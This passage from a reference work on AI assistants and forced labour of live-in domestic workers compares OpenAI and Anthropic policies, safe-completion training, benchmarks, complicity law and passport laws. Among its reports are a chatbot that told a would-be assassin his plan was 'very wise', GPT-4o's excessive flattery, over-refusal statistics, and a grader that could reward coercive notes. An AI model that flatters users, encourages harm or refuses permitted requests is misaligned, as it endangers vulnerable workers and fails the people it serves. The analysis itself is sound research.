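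Two smaller changes are also relevant to households. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law. OpenAI has also added a note that the model should not get round a prohibition by delegating a task or acting indirectly, which matters when an assistant can pass work to other software.

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version published in late November 2026, addresses users directly. Several of its general prohibitions could apply to someone who employs a live-in worker:

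| What Anthropic prohibits | A household request it could cover |
|---|---|
| Engaging in or facilitating human trafficking | Planning to recruit a worker with false promises and keep her by threats |
| Monitoring a person's location, movements, communications or online activity without her consent | Following a nanny's phone on her day off without telling her |
| Abusive practices that exploit a person's economic situation, such as predatory lending | Drafting a loan for recruitment fees that she could never repay |
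| Spreading misleading information about laws | Telling a carer that the law requires her employer to hold her passport |
| Falsifying employment records | Producing a payslip for wages that the family did not pay |
| Intimidating or humiliating a person | Writing a message that threatens a maid with deportation |

The policy mentions trafficking but does not use the term "forced labour", which appears in OpenAI's red lines. The difference matters when a family recruits a worker honestly and only later coerces her, because this can be forced labour without being trafficking. A ban on breaking any other applicable law will usually cover such cases, but whether it does depends on national law.

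The clause on tracking does not apply to monitoring that people have agreed to. Anthropic's examples are fraud checks on a bank account and apps whose users have opted in. A nanny's agreement to a tracker is much weaker evidence of consent than an app user's, because she may lose her job, her room and her visa if she refuses, whereas the app user can delete the app. The policy does not explain how to judge consent in such an unequal relationship. The clause still protects her better than a neighbouring one on monitoring devices, which depends on authorisation from the system's owner. If the family bought her phone, it may be able to give that authorisation itself, but it cannot consent to tracking on her behalf.

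Anthropic has further requirements for what it calls high-risk recommendations, which in employment include recommendations about hiring, setting or changing hours and pay, evaluating a worker's behaviour, and disciplining or dismissing her. A qualified person must review the recommendation, have the authority to change it and remain responsible for the decision. The user must also tell the worker that AI helped to produce it. If a mother asks Claude whether to cut a carer's pay for breaking a vase and acts on the answer, she would have to tell the carer that AI helped to produce the recommendation. It is doubtful whether she is a qualified person, which Anthropic defines as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field.

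These requirements do not apply to general explanations of the law, internal drafting that is not itself the final recommendation, or carrying out a decision that a person has already made. For example, they do not apply when a mother has decided to deduct $50 and wants Claude only to recalculate the month's wages, although the general prohibitions still bind her. Because the requirements are meant to keep people from relying too heavily on a machine's judgement, they do little for a worker whose employer made a bad decision without any help.

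The provision on locks has a similar weakness. Anthropic counts "locks and barriers that could confine a person" as high-risk when they act on Claude's output without human approval. Someone with the right training has to supervise the lock and be able to halt it whenever necessary. If the link to Claude drops, the lock has to shut down or stay in a safe position. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. A lock that could trap someone in a fire does not meet that test. But the provision does not cover an employer who approves each command himself, and where it does apply, the person able to release the lock may be the employer who wanted the worker confined. Such cases have to come under the prohibitions on trafficking, intimidation or breaking the law.

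Anthropic monitors use to enforce the policy and can warn users or slow, limit or end their access. It also blocks some outputs in real time, but notes that a blocked output does not necessarily mean the user has broken the rules.

### How Anthropic's constitution weighs harm

Anthropic addresses its January 2026 constitution to Claude and asks the model to consider how likely a request is to lead to harm, given the plausible reasons for sending it, and how much difference an answer would make if the information is freely available. Claude should also consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether Claude would cause it directly, whether the person at risk has consented, and how vulnerable those involved are.

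In the case of the nanny's passport, some of these factors favor helping and others weigh against it. Most families who ask mean no harm, at most one worker is at risk, and anyone can write a polite note without Claude. But the nanny is about to become unusually dependent on the household, nobody has asked for her consent, and the harm would be serious if she were later unable to leave. The constitution gives no formula for combining these factors, so its effect depends heavily on whether the model accounts for how vulnerable a live-in worker is.

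Anthropic also suggests that when Claude answers a stranger, it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Many people send similar messages, so Claude's way of answering works more like a policy than a single choice. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse them. Others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit is large.

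A stated bad purpose changes the assessment under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Claude should explain how to reset a bank account password, but not to someone who says they want to get into their grandmother's account to steal her money. OpenAI's reason is that answering would endorse the illicit aim. Anthropic's is that the stated purpose is strong evidence of how the answer will be used, and that it rules out most of the innocent people Claude might imagine sending the request.

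### From refusal training to safe completion

Written rules don't affect an assistant's replies until the developer turns them into behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process", and adds that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. In outline, developers first train a model on example conversations in which the replies follow the rules. The model then produces many replies, a grader (often another model given the policy) scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The resulting tendencies carry over fairly well to requests like those in training and less predictably to others.

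For several years, developers trained models for safety mainly by teaching them to answer acceptable requests fully and refuse harmful ones. OpenAI's August 2025 paper on safe completion criticizes this method for making the response depend entirely on the user's apparent intent. A malicious user who hides their purpose may get a complete answer, while an innocent user whose wording sounds alarming may get nothing. The method handles dual-use requests worst, because the best reply to them often lies between a full answer and a refusal.

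Safe completion moves the judgement from the user's intent to the content of the reply. During the reinforcement stage of training, the grader gives each reply one score for safety and another for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. A dangerous reply therefore earns almost nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody. A reply can also count as helpful if it declines the harmful part and offers a good alternative. With invented scores, three possible replies to the nanny's employer might compare like this:

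| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, persuasive note telling her that the passport must stay in the family's safe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A short explanation of why she should control her passport, and a note offering her a lockable drawer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

OpenAI used safe completion to train GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It also ran controlled experiments in which the training method was the main difference. In both comparisons, safe completion made replies considerably more helpful and also safer, especially for dual-use requests. The remaining failures were less severe. However, OpenAI was testing its own models on its own prompts, and the paper focuses mainly on dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. In September 2025 OpenAI added the approach to its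 Model Spec, whose release notes call it an updated "refusal style".

In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for an advertisement for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people". The model should write an appealing advertisement without the racial exclusion and explain the omission. The same approach would suit requests from the many families who advertise for a nanny of a particular nationality.

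In most household requests, however, the harmful part is harder to remove. A more detailed answer about explosives is more dangerous, so a model can stay safe by keeping its answer general. A note to a nanny about her passport contains no dangerous details, but it is harmful because of what the employer wants her to accept. A more tactful version may be worse for her because she is less likely to object. Safe completion still works here, but the model has to change the arrangement the employer proposes rather than use vaguer language.

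The grader, too, must recognise the problem. If it treated the persuasive note in the table as just a courteous message about storing documents, it might score the note 1.0 for safety. The note's reward would then rise to 0.90, the highest of the three, and training would teach the model to write such notes well. The published descriptions of the method do not show whether OpenAI's graders recognise holding identity documents as a sign of forced labour.

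When OpenAI published the new Model Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin reports, and said it was testing new training methods to teach the five values.

### What the tests measure

*SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own documents. It broke the documents into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge whether the replies complied. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The judges included the developers' own models, so the gaps are harder to blame on outsiders misreading the rules. But models from the same company can also agree because they share a blind spot, possibly including one about employers keeping workers' passports.

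*SpecEval* cites, among other failures, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Flattery is a particular risk with household employers because the assistant hears only their side. A mother who writes that her maid is ungrateful and can't be trusted with a key may want agreement more than advice, and an assistant that agrees pushes her towards tighter control.

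Other tests collect harmful requests and count how often a model complies. They usually sort the requests by type of hazard and group labour trafficking, where it appears, with very different crimes. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content, places it under non-violent crimes, along with fraud, burglary, drug offences and hacking. A good score for that category could hide poor performance on forced labour. Prompts written to represent a crime also tend to name it or describe it plainly, unlike the request from the nanny's employer, who asks how to be polite.

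Tests of over-refusal measure the opposite error. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe ones. Current models have improved a lot since then. But because the safe prompts use alarming words innocently, a model can get better at answering them without getting better at detecting the alarming meaning that may lie behind an employer's ordinary words about a passport or a curfew, such as "so she doesn't run away".

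No published test appears to use requests from people who employ live-in workers. Even excellent scores on existing tests of harmful compliance and over-refusal therefore cannot show how often assistants help an employer keep a worker's passport or delay wages, or how often they refuse to help a family that only wants to pay on the fifth of the month. They also cannot show whether the answers differ between Singapore and Saudi Arabia, or between English and Arabic.

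Such a test would not be hard to build. Researchers could write pairs of messages that differ only in the stated purpose, as OpenAI does with the sphere, and add a third version in which the employer gives no reason. Former domestic workers and labour inspectors could then grade the replies. They would need to judge what the household would probably do next, and whether that would make the worker more or less free to leave. Counting refusals would not be enough, because a model could answer every message about passports and still do well if its answers led families to let the worker keep their passport.

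## Where help becomes facilitation

Graders would also need a standard for when a helpful reply becomes part of the employer's wrong. Courts and philosophers have had to decide this for human helpers, such as a locksmith, an employment agent or a friend who writes a letter. Facilitation is help that contributes to a wrong the helper knows about or has good reason to suspect. Some philosophers think this is enough for blame, but courts often require more before they punish the helper.

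### Aiding and abetting

UK courts can convict someone who helps with a crime as if they had committed it themselves. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the helper must have encouraged or assisted the offender, and must have intended to do so while knowing the facts that make the offender's act a crime. The help can take almost any form and can be slight. In a 1997 case, the Court of Appeal considered a man who hears that someone plans to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would be enough encouragement by itself.

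Facilitation requires both assistance and a guilty mind. A locksmith who fits a bolt to the outside of a maid's bedroom door helps the family lock her in, but he lacks the guilty mind if he believes the room is a store cupboard. If the family tells him who sleeps there and why they want the bolt, he meets both requirements.

American courts also look for a culpable state of mind. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gun manufacturers liable for violence by drug cartels. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the Court required "conscious" and "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Merchants are not liable for every criminal misuse of their goods, even if they know that some buyers will misuse them.

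The Court ruled similarly in March 2026 in a copyright case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that such a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

Both rulings favour AI developers, because a company that knows a few of its millions of users will try to control a domestic worker is in much the same position as the gun manufacturer. The comparison is weaker when applied to a single reply. The manufacturer sells the same gun to everyone and seldom hears what the buyer intends, but an employer may tell an assistant the plan and get a reply tailored to it.

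Even tailored help does not always lead to liability. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued the technology company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system for the Chinese government, knowing that officials would use it to persecute them, and they listed forced labour among the abuses. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court majority ruled in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because Congress did not say that it did. The ruling concerned who may create such claims and did not clear Cisco of the alleged conduct, and a helper who cannot be sued may still have done something wrong.

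### The US claim against those who benefit

Section 1595 (*Civil remedy*, U.S. Code, 2023) lets a victim of forced labour sue the perpetrator for damages. She can also sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was breaking the laws on forced labour and trafficking. Congress created the right to sue in 2003 and in 2008 extended it to cover people who benefit. *Understanding Labor Trafficking Laws as Litigation Surges* (Mikula, Manno and Arko, 2025) reports a sharp rise in such suits against companies over their supply chains.

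For the related criminal offence, the U.S. Code requires prosecutors to show that the person who benefited knew about the forced labour or recklessly disregarded it. "Should have known" is a lower standard, under which a court can hold people liable for missing what a reasonable person would have noticed.

A maid agency could easily meet that standard if, for example, it collects a monthly fee from a family whose maid has rung twice to say that they lock her in. The section applies less clearly to an AI developer. The developer receives a subscription fee, but the price is the same whatever the employer asks, and a victim would have to show that selling a general product amounted to taking part in the household's venture. Her case would be stronger if the company sold an app for managing maids and had designed it to advise employers on keeping their maids' passports.

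### How philosophers grade complicity

Moral blame for helping with a wrong can come in degrees, although a court has to find a helper liable or not. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that people can be involved in someone else's wrong in many ways, some worse than others. In a 2017 précis of the book, published under the same title, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to another person's wrong that is causal or potentially causal.

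If a husband keeps a worker's passport while his wife tells her that she can't leave, each is fully responsible for the wrong they commit together. An agent who advised them to do it is complicit. A neighbour who hears about it years later and doesn't care has not contributed to it. But if the neighbour knew at the time, and the couple carried on because they were sure nobody would report them, the neighbour's silence did contribute.

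The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their assessment of blame as a formula:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew the act was wrong. B is how bad the main wrong is. C is the size of the contribution, including how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of events and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

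A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but bears no blame, because the teller's responsibility for the act (R) is zero. The agent who advised the couple is responsible for the advice but may not care whether the worker stays. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, suppose the agent's responsibility is 1, the badness of the wrong (B) is 0.6, the agent's contribution (C) is 0.5 and the purpose shared with the couple (S) is 0. The agent's blame is then 0.30. If the agent also wants to trap the worker, because a replacement would cost the agency money, and S rises to 0.4, the blame rises to 0.70.

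The formula works better as a list of considerations than as a measurement. Read literally, it implies that someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing is to blame, although Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity requires a contribution. It is still useful for separating contribution from shared purpose. In their account, a helper can be to blame without wanting the wrong to happen, and it can be enough that the helper should have known they were contributing. That is closer to the section 1595 standard than to the one for aiding and abetting.

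Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the lesser evil. An aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. An assistant that helps a coercive employer calculate overdue wages makes the household run more smoothly, but it also helps the worker get the money she may need to leave.

### What carries over to an assistant

An AI assistant can contribute to harm as fully as a person can, because a threatening letter frightens a maid just as much if software wrote it. An assistant can also encourage harm. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks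 a human who had written the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

The legal concept of a guilty mind cannot be applied to an AI assistant, at least under present law. Krook notes that an AI system is not a legal person, cannot "act" in the legal sense and has no mind in which to form an intention. A test for assistants therefore has to be based on the purpose the employer has shown. Knowledge can be applied in a reduced form, since anyone can check whether a conversation gave good reason to suspect coercion without settling whether a model knows anything. Benefit cannot be applied to the assistant, because the developer receives the money.

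Assistants should not adopt the courts' standard of proof either, which is high because a conviction can send someone to prison. An employer loses very little if an assistant leaves one paragraph out of a reply, so weaker evidence is enough to justify the omission. A poor rule for leaving things out could still do a lot of damage, because a popular assistant would repeat the mistake with thousands of families.

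In Lepora and Goodin's terms, an assistant is perhaps best understood as a contributor without responsibility, which leaves the blame with people. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI-generated abuse images, treating the user as the main offender and whoever is responsible for the model as a possible accomplice.

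A Florida investigation may test whether an AI company can be criminally liable for helping a user commit a crime. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 university shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), cites a state law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. No outcome appears to be public yet. In September Uthmeier also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, as Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

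*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts accomplice law to test models. It uses the term "complicit facilitation" for guidance or support that enables a user's illicit instruction. The researchers combined scenarios from Chinese and American court judgments with 50 kinds of illicit intent and gave 5,747 resulting instructions to ten models. OpenAI's GPT-4o avoided giving illicit help in only about 57 per cent of cases. The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

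The pattern may still hold even if the rates have changed. The models were more careful about violent crimes and those with long sentences than about common, less extreme offences, and they were more easily persuaded by deceptive justifications. Models probably treat withholding a maid's wages more like a common offence than a violent one, though Wang and colleagues do not report a separate result for forced labour.

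### A test of four questions

The following test is this reference's synthesis of the law, the philosophy and the forced-labour indicators. No court or developer has adopted it, and nobody has yet tried it on real replies.

1. What purpose has the employer shown?
2. Does the answer add specific means the employer lacked?
3. Does it make refusing or leaving harder for the worker?
4. Would a lawful alternative meet the legitimate aim?

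The first question takes the place of the legal requirement of a guilty mind. The assistant answers it from what the employer has written, including passing remarks, and doesn't hold it against an employer who gives no reasons.

The second consideration is whether the assistant would contribute to coercion. It could do so by providing a specific means, such as a script, a device setting, a repayment schedule or an argument for overcoming the worker's objections. Approving the plan also counts, because an anxious employer may go ahead only after being told that it is reasonable. Explaining the law rarely provides a specific means of coercion, and the assistant should do it even for an employer with bad intentions.

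The third question matters most because it is directly about coercion. If the answer is no, the assistant should help, even if the employer is stingy or rude. For example, it should write a strict cleaning rota for a family that asks for one, as long as the hours are lawful and the worker can turn down the job.

The assistant should leave out any part of its help that would keep the worker from leaving. Some arrangements do this whatever the employer intends, as when a family wants sole access to her passport. In other cases it depends on how the employer will use the answer, and the assistant should go by what the employer has said about the purpose. For example, it should help with a self-locking front door unless the employer has said the lock is meant to keep the maid in.

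The assistant uses the fourth question to decide what to offer instead. Most employers have an aim they can meet lawfully, such as protecting a fee or knowing a parent is safe. If an employer has no such aim, the assistant should decline that part of the request and explain why.

The third question is the weak point because the assistant has to make a prediction about someone it has never spoken to. A worker with savings and a sister nearby may be little affected by an arrangement that would trap someone else. When the assistant doesn't know the worker's circumstances, it is safer to assume the worker is as dependent on the employer as live-in workers usually are, at least where the alternative would be a small burden on the family.

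### A worked example

Suppose an employer writes, "What's the best way to store our helper's passport? She must not leave early." Anyone might ask the question, but the second sentence suggests that the employer sees the passport as a way to keep her in the job until her contract ends.

Bayes' rule shows how much the second sentence should change the assessment. Assume that 60 per cent of coercive employers would add it, and 2 per cent of all others. Both figures are invented. If *p* is the share of senders who are coercive before anyone reads the remark, the share among those who add it is:

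0.60*p* ÷ (0.60*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The example sets *p* to the forced-labour rates from the ILO's survey of workers in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. The table applies these rates to 10,000 imaginary employers who ask about storing a passport.

| Starting probability | Coercive employers who add the remark | Other employers who add it | Chance that a sender who adds it is coercive |
|---|---|---|---|
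| 4% (Thailand) | 60% of 400 = 240 | 2% of 9,600 = 192 | 240 ÷ 432 = 56% |
| 7% (Singapore) | 60% of 700 = 420 | 2% of 9,300 = 186 | 420 ÷ 606 = 69% |
| 29% (Malaysia) | 60% of 2,900 = 1,740 | 2% of 7,100 = 142 | 1,740 ÷ 1,882 = 92% |

The remark raises the probability of coercion so much because, in the example, coercive employers are thirty times as likely as other employers to make it. Among employers who don't make it, the probability falls to about 2, 3 and 14 per cent. This supports treating a question about storage without the remark as innocent in most cases.

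The 2 per cent figure may be far too low. Many of the Lebanese employers worried about losing their recruitment fee, and a worried family could easily write "she must not leave early" without planning to stop her. If 10 per cent of other employers added that remark, the three results would drop to 20, 31 and 71 per cent.

The starting probabilities are real survey results, but they don't represent the people who write to an assistant well. The ILO counted workers in forced labour, who may have been coerced by a recruiter rather than their employer. It did not count employers who were planning coercion, let alone those who ask a chatbot about it. People who ask may be more conscientious than average, since a confident abuser has little reason to ask. They may also be more worried about losing a worker, or may be hiring for the first time and have done nothing yet.

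An assistant could respond in three ways. With full help, it would recommend a good safe for the worker's passport, perhaps with a code that only the parents know. This would add little to what the parents could do alone, since anyone can lock a drawer, but it would imply that the plan is sensible. It would also harm workers even when the families following the advice mean well, because a worker who can't reach her passport may feel trapped.

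To offer a lawful alternative, the assistant would suggest a lockable box to which the worker holds the key, and say briefly that she must be able to take her passport and leave. It would then address the employer's worry about her leaving early by suggesting the agency's replacement guarantee, insurance, or a notice period that applies to both sides. This gives an honest employer nearly everything they wanted without helping a coercive one hold the worker. It also shows a coercive employer that the assistant has recognised the plan.

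An assistant that refuses avoids endorsing the plan, but it gives honest employers no help and stops hardly anyone from using a safe. It also loses the chance to correct a family that is repeating an agent's bad advice. That chance is modest, since knowing the rule changed little among the Lebanese employers, but offering the correction takes almost no effort.

The lawful alternative is the best of the three options whether the probability is 20 per cent or 92 per cent, so the assistant can choose it without an accurate estimate. The estimate matters more when a request has no good alternative. If the employer asked only for a message that would frighten the helper into staying, the assistant would have little to offer instead and should decline to write it.

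### Objections to the test

Much of what an assistant might withhold is freely available. OpenAI makes a related argument in its defence against three suits over the Florida shooting, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Availability is a strong objection to withholding facts, and the second question largely allows for it. An employer can look up how a safe works or what a contract permits, so withholding these things achieves little.

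The argument that an employer could get the same help elsewhere is much weaker for a reply written for one household. No website has a letter in a particular maid's language that answers her objections. Lepora and Goodin's account also allows for contributions that are only potentially causal, so an agent who advises a family to lock its maid in has contributed even if another agent would have given the same advice.

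Honest employers may also object that refusal insults them. In the example's 4 per cent case, 44 of every 100 people who add the remark are not coercive. If an assistant refused everyone who asked about storing a passport, with or without the remark, almost all the people it turned away would be innocent.

For this reason, the test seldom leads to refusal, and a refusal on its own does little good. In Wang and colleagues' study, a small Llama model gave a safe answer to 83 per cent of the Chinese instructions but offered a warning or guidance in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. A warning or guidance can still offend if it turns into a lecture, and an employer who really is looking after the passport at the helper's request may resent even one sentence about her right to take it back. That resentment seems minor compared with what a worker could lose if the assistant left the sentence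 out.

Others argue, with good reason, that an assistant should not police private households. The assistant hears only one side and can't investigate, and people need to be able to ask embarrassing questions at home. The gun case also shows that American law does not hold sellers responsible for everything their customers do.

But an assistant that declines to help is not policing the employer, just as a locksmith who won't fit a bolt to the outside of a maid's bedroom has not searched the house or punished anyone. Under the third question, the assistant also stays out of most domestic matters, including whether the family is kind or the food is good, unless the conditions are abusive or help to hold the worker there. The objection would be stronger if assistants reported employers to the authorities over an ambiguous remark. In the example, that could mean reporting 44 innocent people for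 every 56 coercive ones, and the worker could lose her job and her visa because of an investigation.

### When local law allows the practice

The law where an employer lives may tolerate a practice that the ILO treats as an indicator of forced labour. The practice can still help to hold someone in forced labour, because the definition in Convention No. 29 does not mention national law. Some of the indicators do depend on national law, however. The ILO's rule of thumb on overtime starts from the hours the law allows, so an assessor has no baseline if the law sets no limit for domestic workers.

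Obeying the law often doesn't conflict with protecting the worker, because the law permits the practice without requiring it. If a country lets employers hold workers' passports, a family there can still legally let the worker keep hers. The assistant should say truthfully that the practice is lawful, explain why it can trap her, and suggest an alternative. It should not try to persuade the family by claiming that the practice is illegal.

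The harder cases arise when the law requires an employer to do something that helps keep a worker in the job. Suppose the employer must tell the immigration authority when she leaves, and she loses her permit as a result. The assistant should explain this duty accurately, since the employer may face a penalty for ignoring it and a careless report could harm the worker further. It can help write a factual notice after she has left, or explain to her in advance what the employer must report and whom she can ask for advice. It should not help the employer use the duty to stop her from leaving, such as by drafting a threat to have her deported if she resigns, because the law doesn't require that.

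Critics could fairly ask why an American company should apply international standards to a family in Riyadh. The case is strongest for forced labour, which OpenAI's published rules prohibit regardless of local law. It is weaker for the more detailed protections in the Domestic Workers Convention, such as the right to spend rest days away from the house, because many governments have not accepted them. An assistant should present those protections as good practice and make clear when they are not the law. But if a restriction on rest days amounts to locking the worker in, the ban on forced labour also applies.

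Anthropic's usage policy is less clear here, because its bans on lawbreaking and trafficking may both fail to cover a coercive practice that is legal under local law. Its ban on intimidation may protect the worker better than either.

### When the worker is under 18

A child's agreement counts for much less than an adult's, and the UN trafficking protocol does not require force or deception when the victim is a child. Good intentions are common in these cases but don't rule out exploitation. A family may take in a niece from a poor village, believing that it is giving her a better life. The ILO quotes a young Zambian woman who said her aunt promised to pay for her schooling but instead "turned me into a maid".

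The first question therefore matters less when the worker is a child. An assistant shouldn't treat kind words about her as permission to help with an exploitative arrangement. The third question is also too narrow, because a 14-year-old may be free to leave but have nowhere to go. The assistant needs to consider whether she should be doing this work at all, which depends on her age, the legal minimum for the job, her hours and schooling, and whether she can reach her parents.

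Some jobs are legal for 16- and 17-year-olds, so an assistant should not refuse every question about a worker under 18. It can help a family that employs a 17-year-old for a few hours of babysitting to write a fair rota and a payslip. If the same family wanted her to live in and be on call all night, the assistant should raise the legal limits before drafting anything.

An assistant should decline some requests involving a child that it might accept for an adult. An adult worker may reasonably ask for an advance on her wages, and an assistant can help write fair terms for repaying it. But if an employer wants an agreement under which a 15-year-old's parents receive a loan and she works until it is repaid, the assistant should not draft it, even if the parents have asked for it. The ILO describes debt bondage arising when people recruit children in exchange for loans to their parents.

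In the passport example, giving a 15-year-old helper the key to the box would not be enough. The assistant should tell the employer to check whether the law allows the arrangement and to involve the local child-protection service and a parent or guardian, unless the parent or guardian is part of the problem. It can still help the employer pay what they owe her, arrange a safe journey home or get her into school. If the employer's messages suggest that she is in immediate danger, the assistant should first advise contacting the emergency services.

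An assistant often won't know the worker's age, and employers may call a girl a "helper" or a "cousin". Asking every employer about age would be excessive, but the assistant has good reason to ask when an employer mentions school or an agreement with the worker's parents. Asking about age is also less insulting than asking about the employer's motives, since the law on hours and permitted work depends on the worker's age.

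Both companies' documents are stricter about children. OpenAI lists child abuse among the harms its models should never facilitate. Anthropic bans facilitating any form of exploitation of a minor, and defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". It also says it will report to the relevant authorities if it detects that a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. An employer who describes such a risk may therefore trigger a report, so the objection about policing households is partly right in those narrow cases. The case for accepting such reports is strong, because a child in someone else's house may have no other way to get help.

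## Requests to hold a worker's passport or papers

Requests to hold a worker's passport are the easiest of the four kinds to answer well, because giving the worker a lockable drawer addresses nearly every honest reason an employer has for keeping it. But according to the ILO, a worker without her identity documents often can't get another job or use essential services, and she may be afraid to ask the authorities or a charity for help. The agency quotes a Nepali cleaner in the United Arab Emirates who said a driver grabbed his passport at immigration. His employer kept it from then on, and without it he couldn't leave the job or move around.

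Losing a passport can also put a worker in breach of immigration law. In Hong Kong, domestic workers often overstay because an employer has kept their passport or obstructed a visa renewal, according to Hugill & Ip's *Legal Protections and Social Challenges for MDW* (2025), a law firm's account of a training session. In the UK, overseas domestic workers may change employers without asking the immigration authorities. But the passport contains the visa, according to the government's *Leaflet for persons coming to the UK as an overseas domestic worker*, so a worker without one has little proof of status to show a new employer. Sharp writes in *Delays Expected* that many workers who reach the charity Kalayaan after fleeing abuse do not have their passports.

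An employer who takes a worker's passport early may never need to threaten her. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026) describes a woman who came to Mauritius legally, with a contract and a visa, and had her passport taken within days. Her wages stopped, she worked 70 hours a week, and she feared deportation if she complained. This is one account from a shelter, but it shows that the timing matters, because her passport was already gone when she had a reason to leave.

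### Access on demand

Retained documents meet the ILO's test if the worker cannot get them on demand and feels that she cannot leave the job without risking their loss. About three-quarters of the employers in the Lebanese survey said they held the worker's passport and would not return it on request, which meets the first condition.

Well-meaning families can overlook how holding a carer's passport may make it harder for her to leave. If the passport is in their safe, she has to ask for it from the people she may be planning to leave, and they will probably want to know why. She may decide not to ask, even if they would have handed it over at once. A family can avoid this by making sure she can get her passport without asking.

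Article 9 of the Domestic Workers Convention, which entitles domestic workers to keep their own papers, is stricter than the indicator. An employer who insists on holding a worker's passport does not meet Article 9, even if he returns it whenever she asks. The Convention does not bind any of the five places compared below, but most of them have a similar rule of their own.

### What national law forbids

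| Place | Rule on holding a worker's passport | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An offence if the holder knows it is someone else's and has no reasonable excuse | S$10,000 fine, ten years in prison, or both |
| Hong Kong | Official guidance forbids it and warns that it may be a crime | Depends on the charge |
| Saudi Arabia | A household may not withhold a passport, papers or belongings | SAR 20,000 fine, three-year ban on recruiting, or both; permanent ban for repeat violations |
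| United Kingdom | An offence to hold someone else's identity document without reasonable excuse | Two years in prison |
| United States | A federal offence only if linked to forced labour, trafficking or a related crime | Fine, five years in prison, or both |

Singapore's offence is the broadest. Section 47(5) of the Passports Act, quoted by the migrant workers' charity TWC2 (2025), requires only that a person holds a foreign passport and knows that it belongs to someone else, so prosecutors don't have to show that an employer meant to trap anyone. The Act makes an exception for people with a "reasonable excuse". TWC2 says the term is unclear but maintains that wanting to control an employee's movements does not qualify. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower (2024) was clearer, telling households never to keep a domestic worker's passport or work permit, even if she or the agency asks them to.

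The British offence, in section 6 of the Identity Documents Act 2010, has a similar structure. An employer who carries a nanny's passport through an airport at her request probably has a reasonable excuse, but one who keeps it so that she can't resign surely doesn't. The government's leaflet says more simply that an employer may not take the passport, and that a worker who can't get access to it can go to the police.

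The law is less clear in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Labour Department's *Handy Guide for Employers of FDHs* says that employers must not keep a helper's passport, identity card, bank card or employment contract, and that doing so "may be a criminal offence". Hong Kong appears to have no general offence like Singapore's, so prosecutors need a charge that fits how the employer got the document and what they did with it.

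Saudi Arabia deals with employers who keep a domestic worker's passport mainly through fines and recruitment bans. Article 15 of the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Regulation for Domestic Workers and Those in Similar Positions* (2024) forbids households to withhold the worker's passport or any of her personal papers. ARY News' *Saudi Arabia issues new guidelines for domestic workers* (2026) gave the same maximum penalties as the regulation in March 2026. These penalties are easy to confuse with the fine of SAR 3,000 per worker that Qayum and Maqbool (2026), in *Increased fine set for unlicensed foreign hiring*, report for keeping a passport or residence permit. That fine falls under the general labour law, which is separate from the domestic worker regulation.

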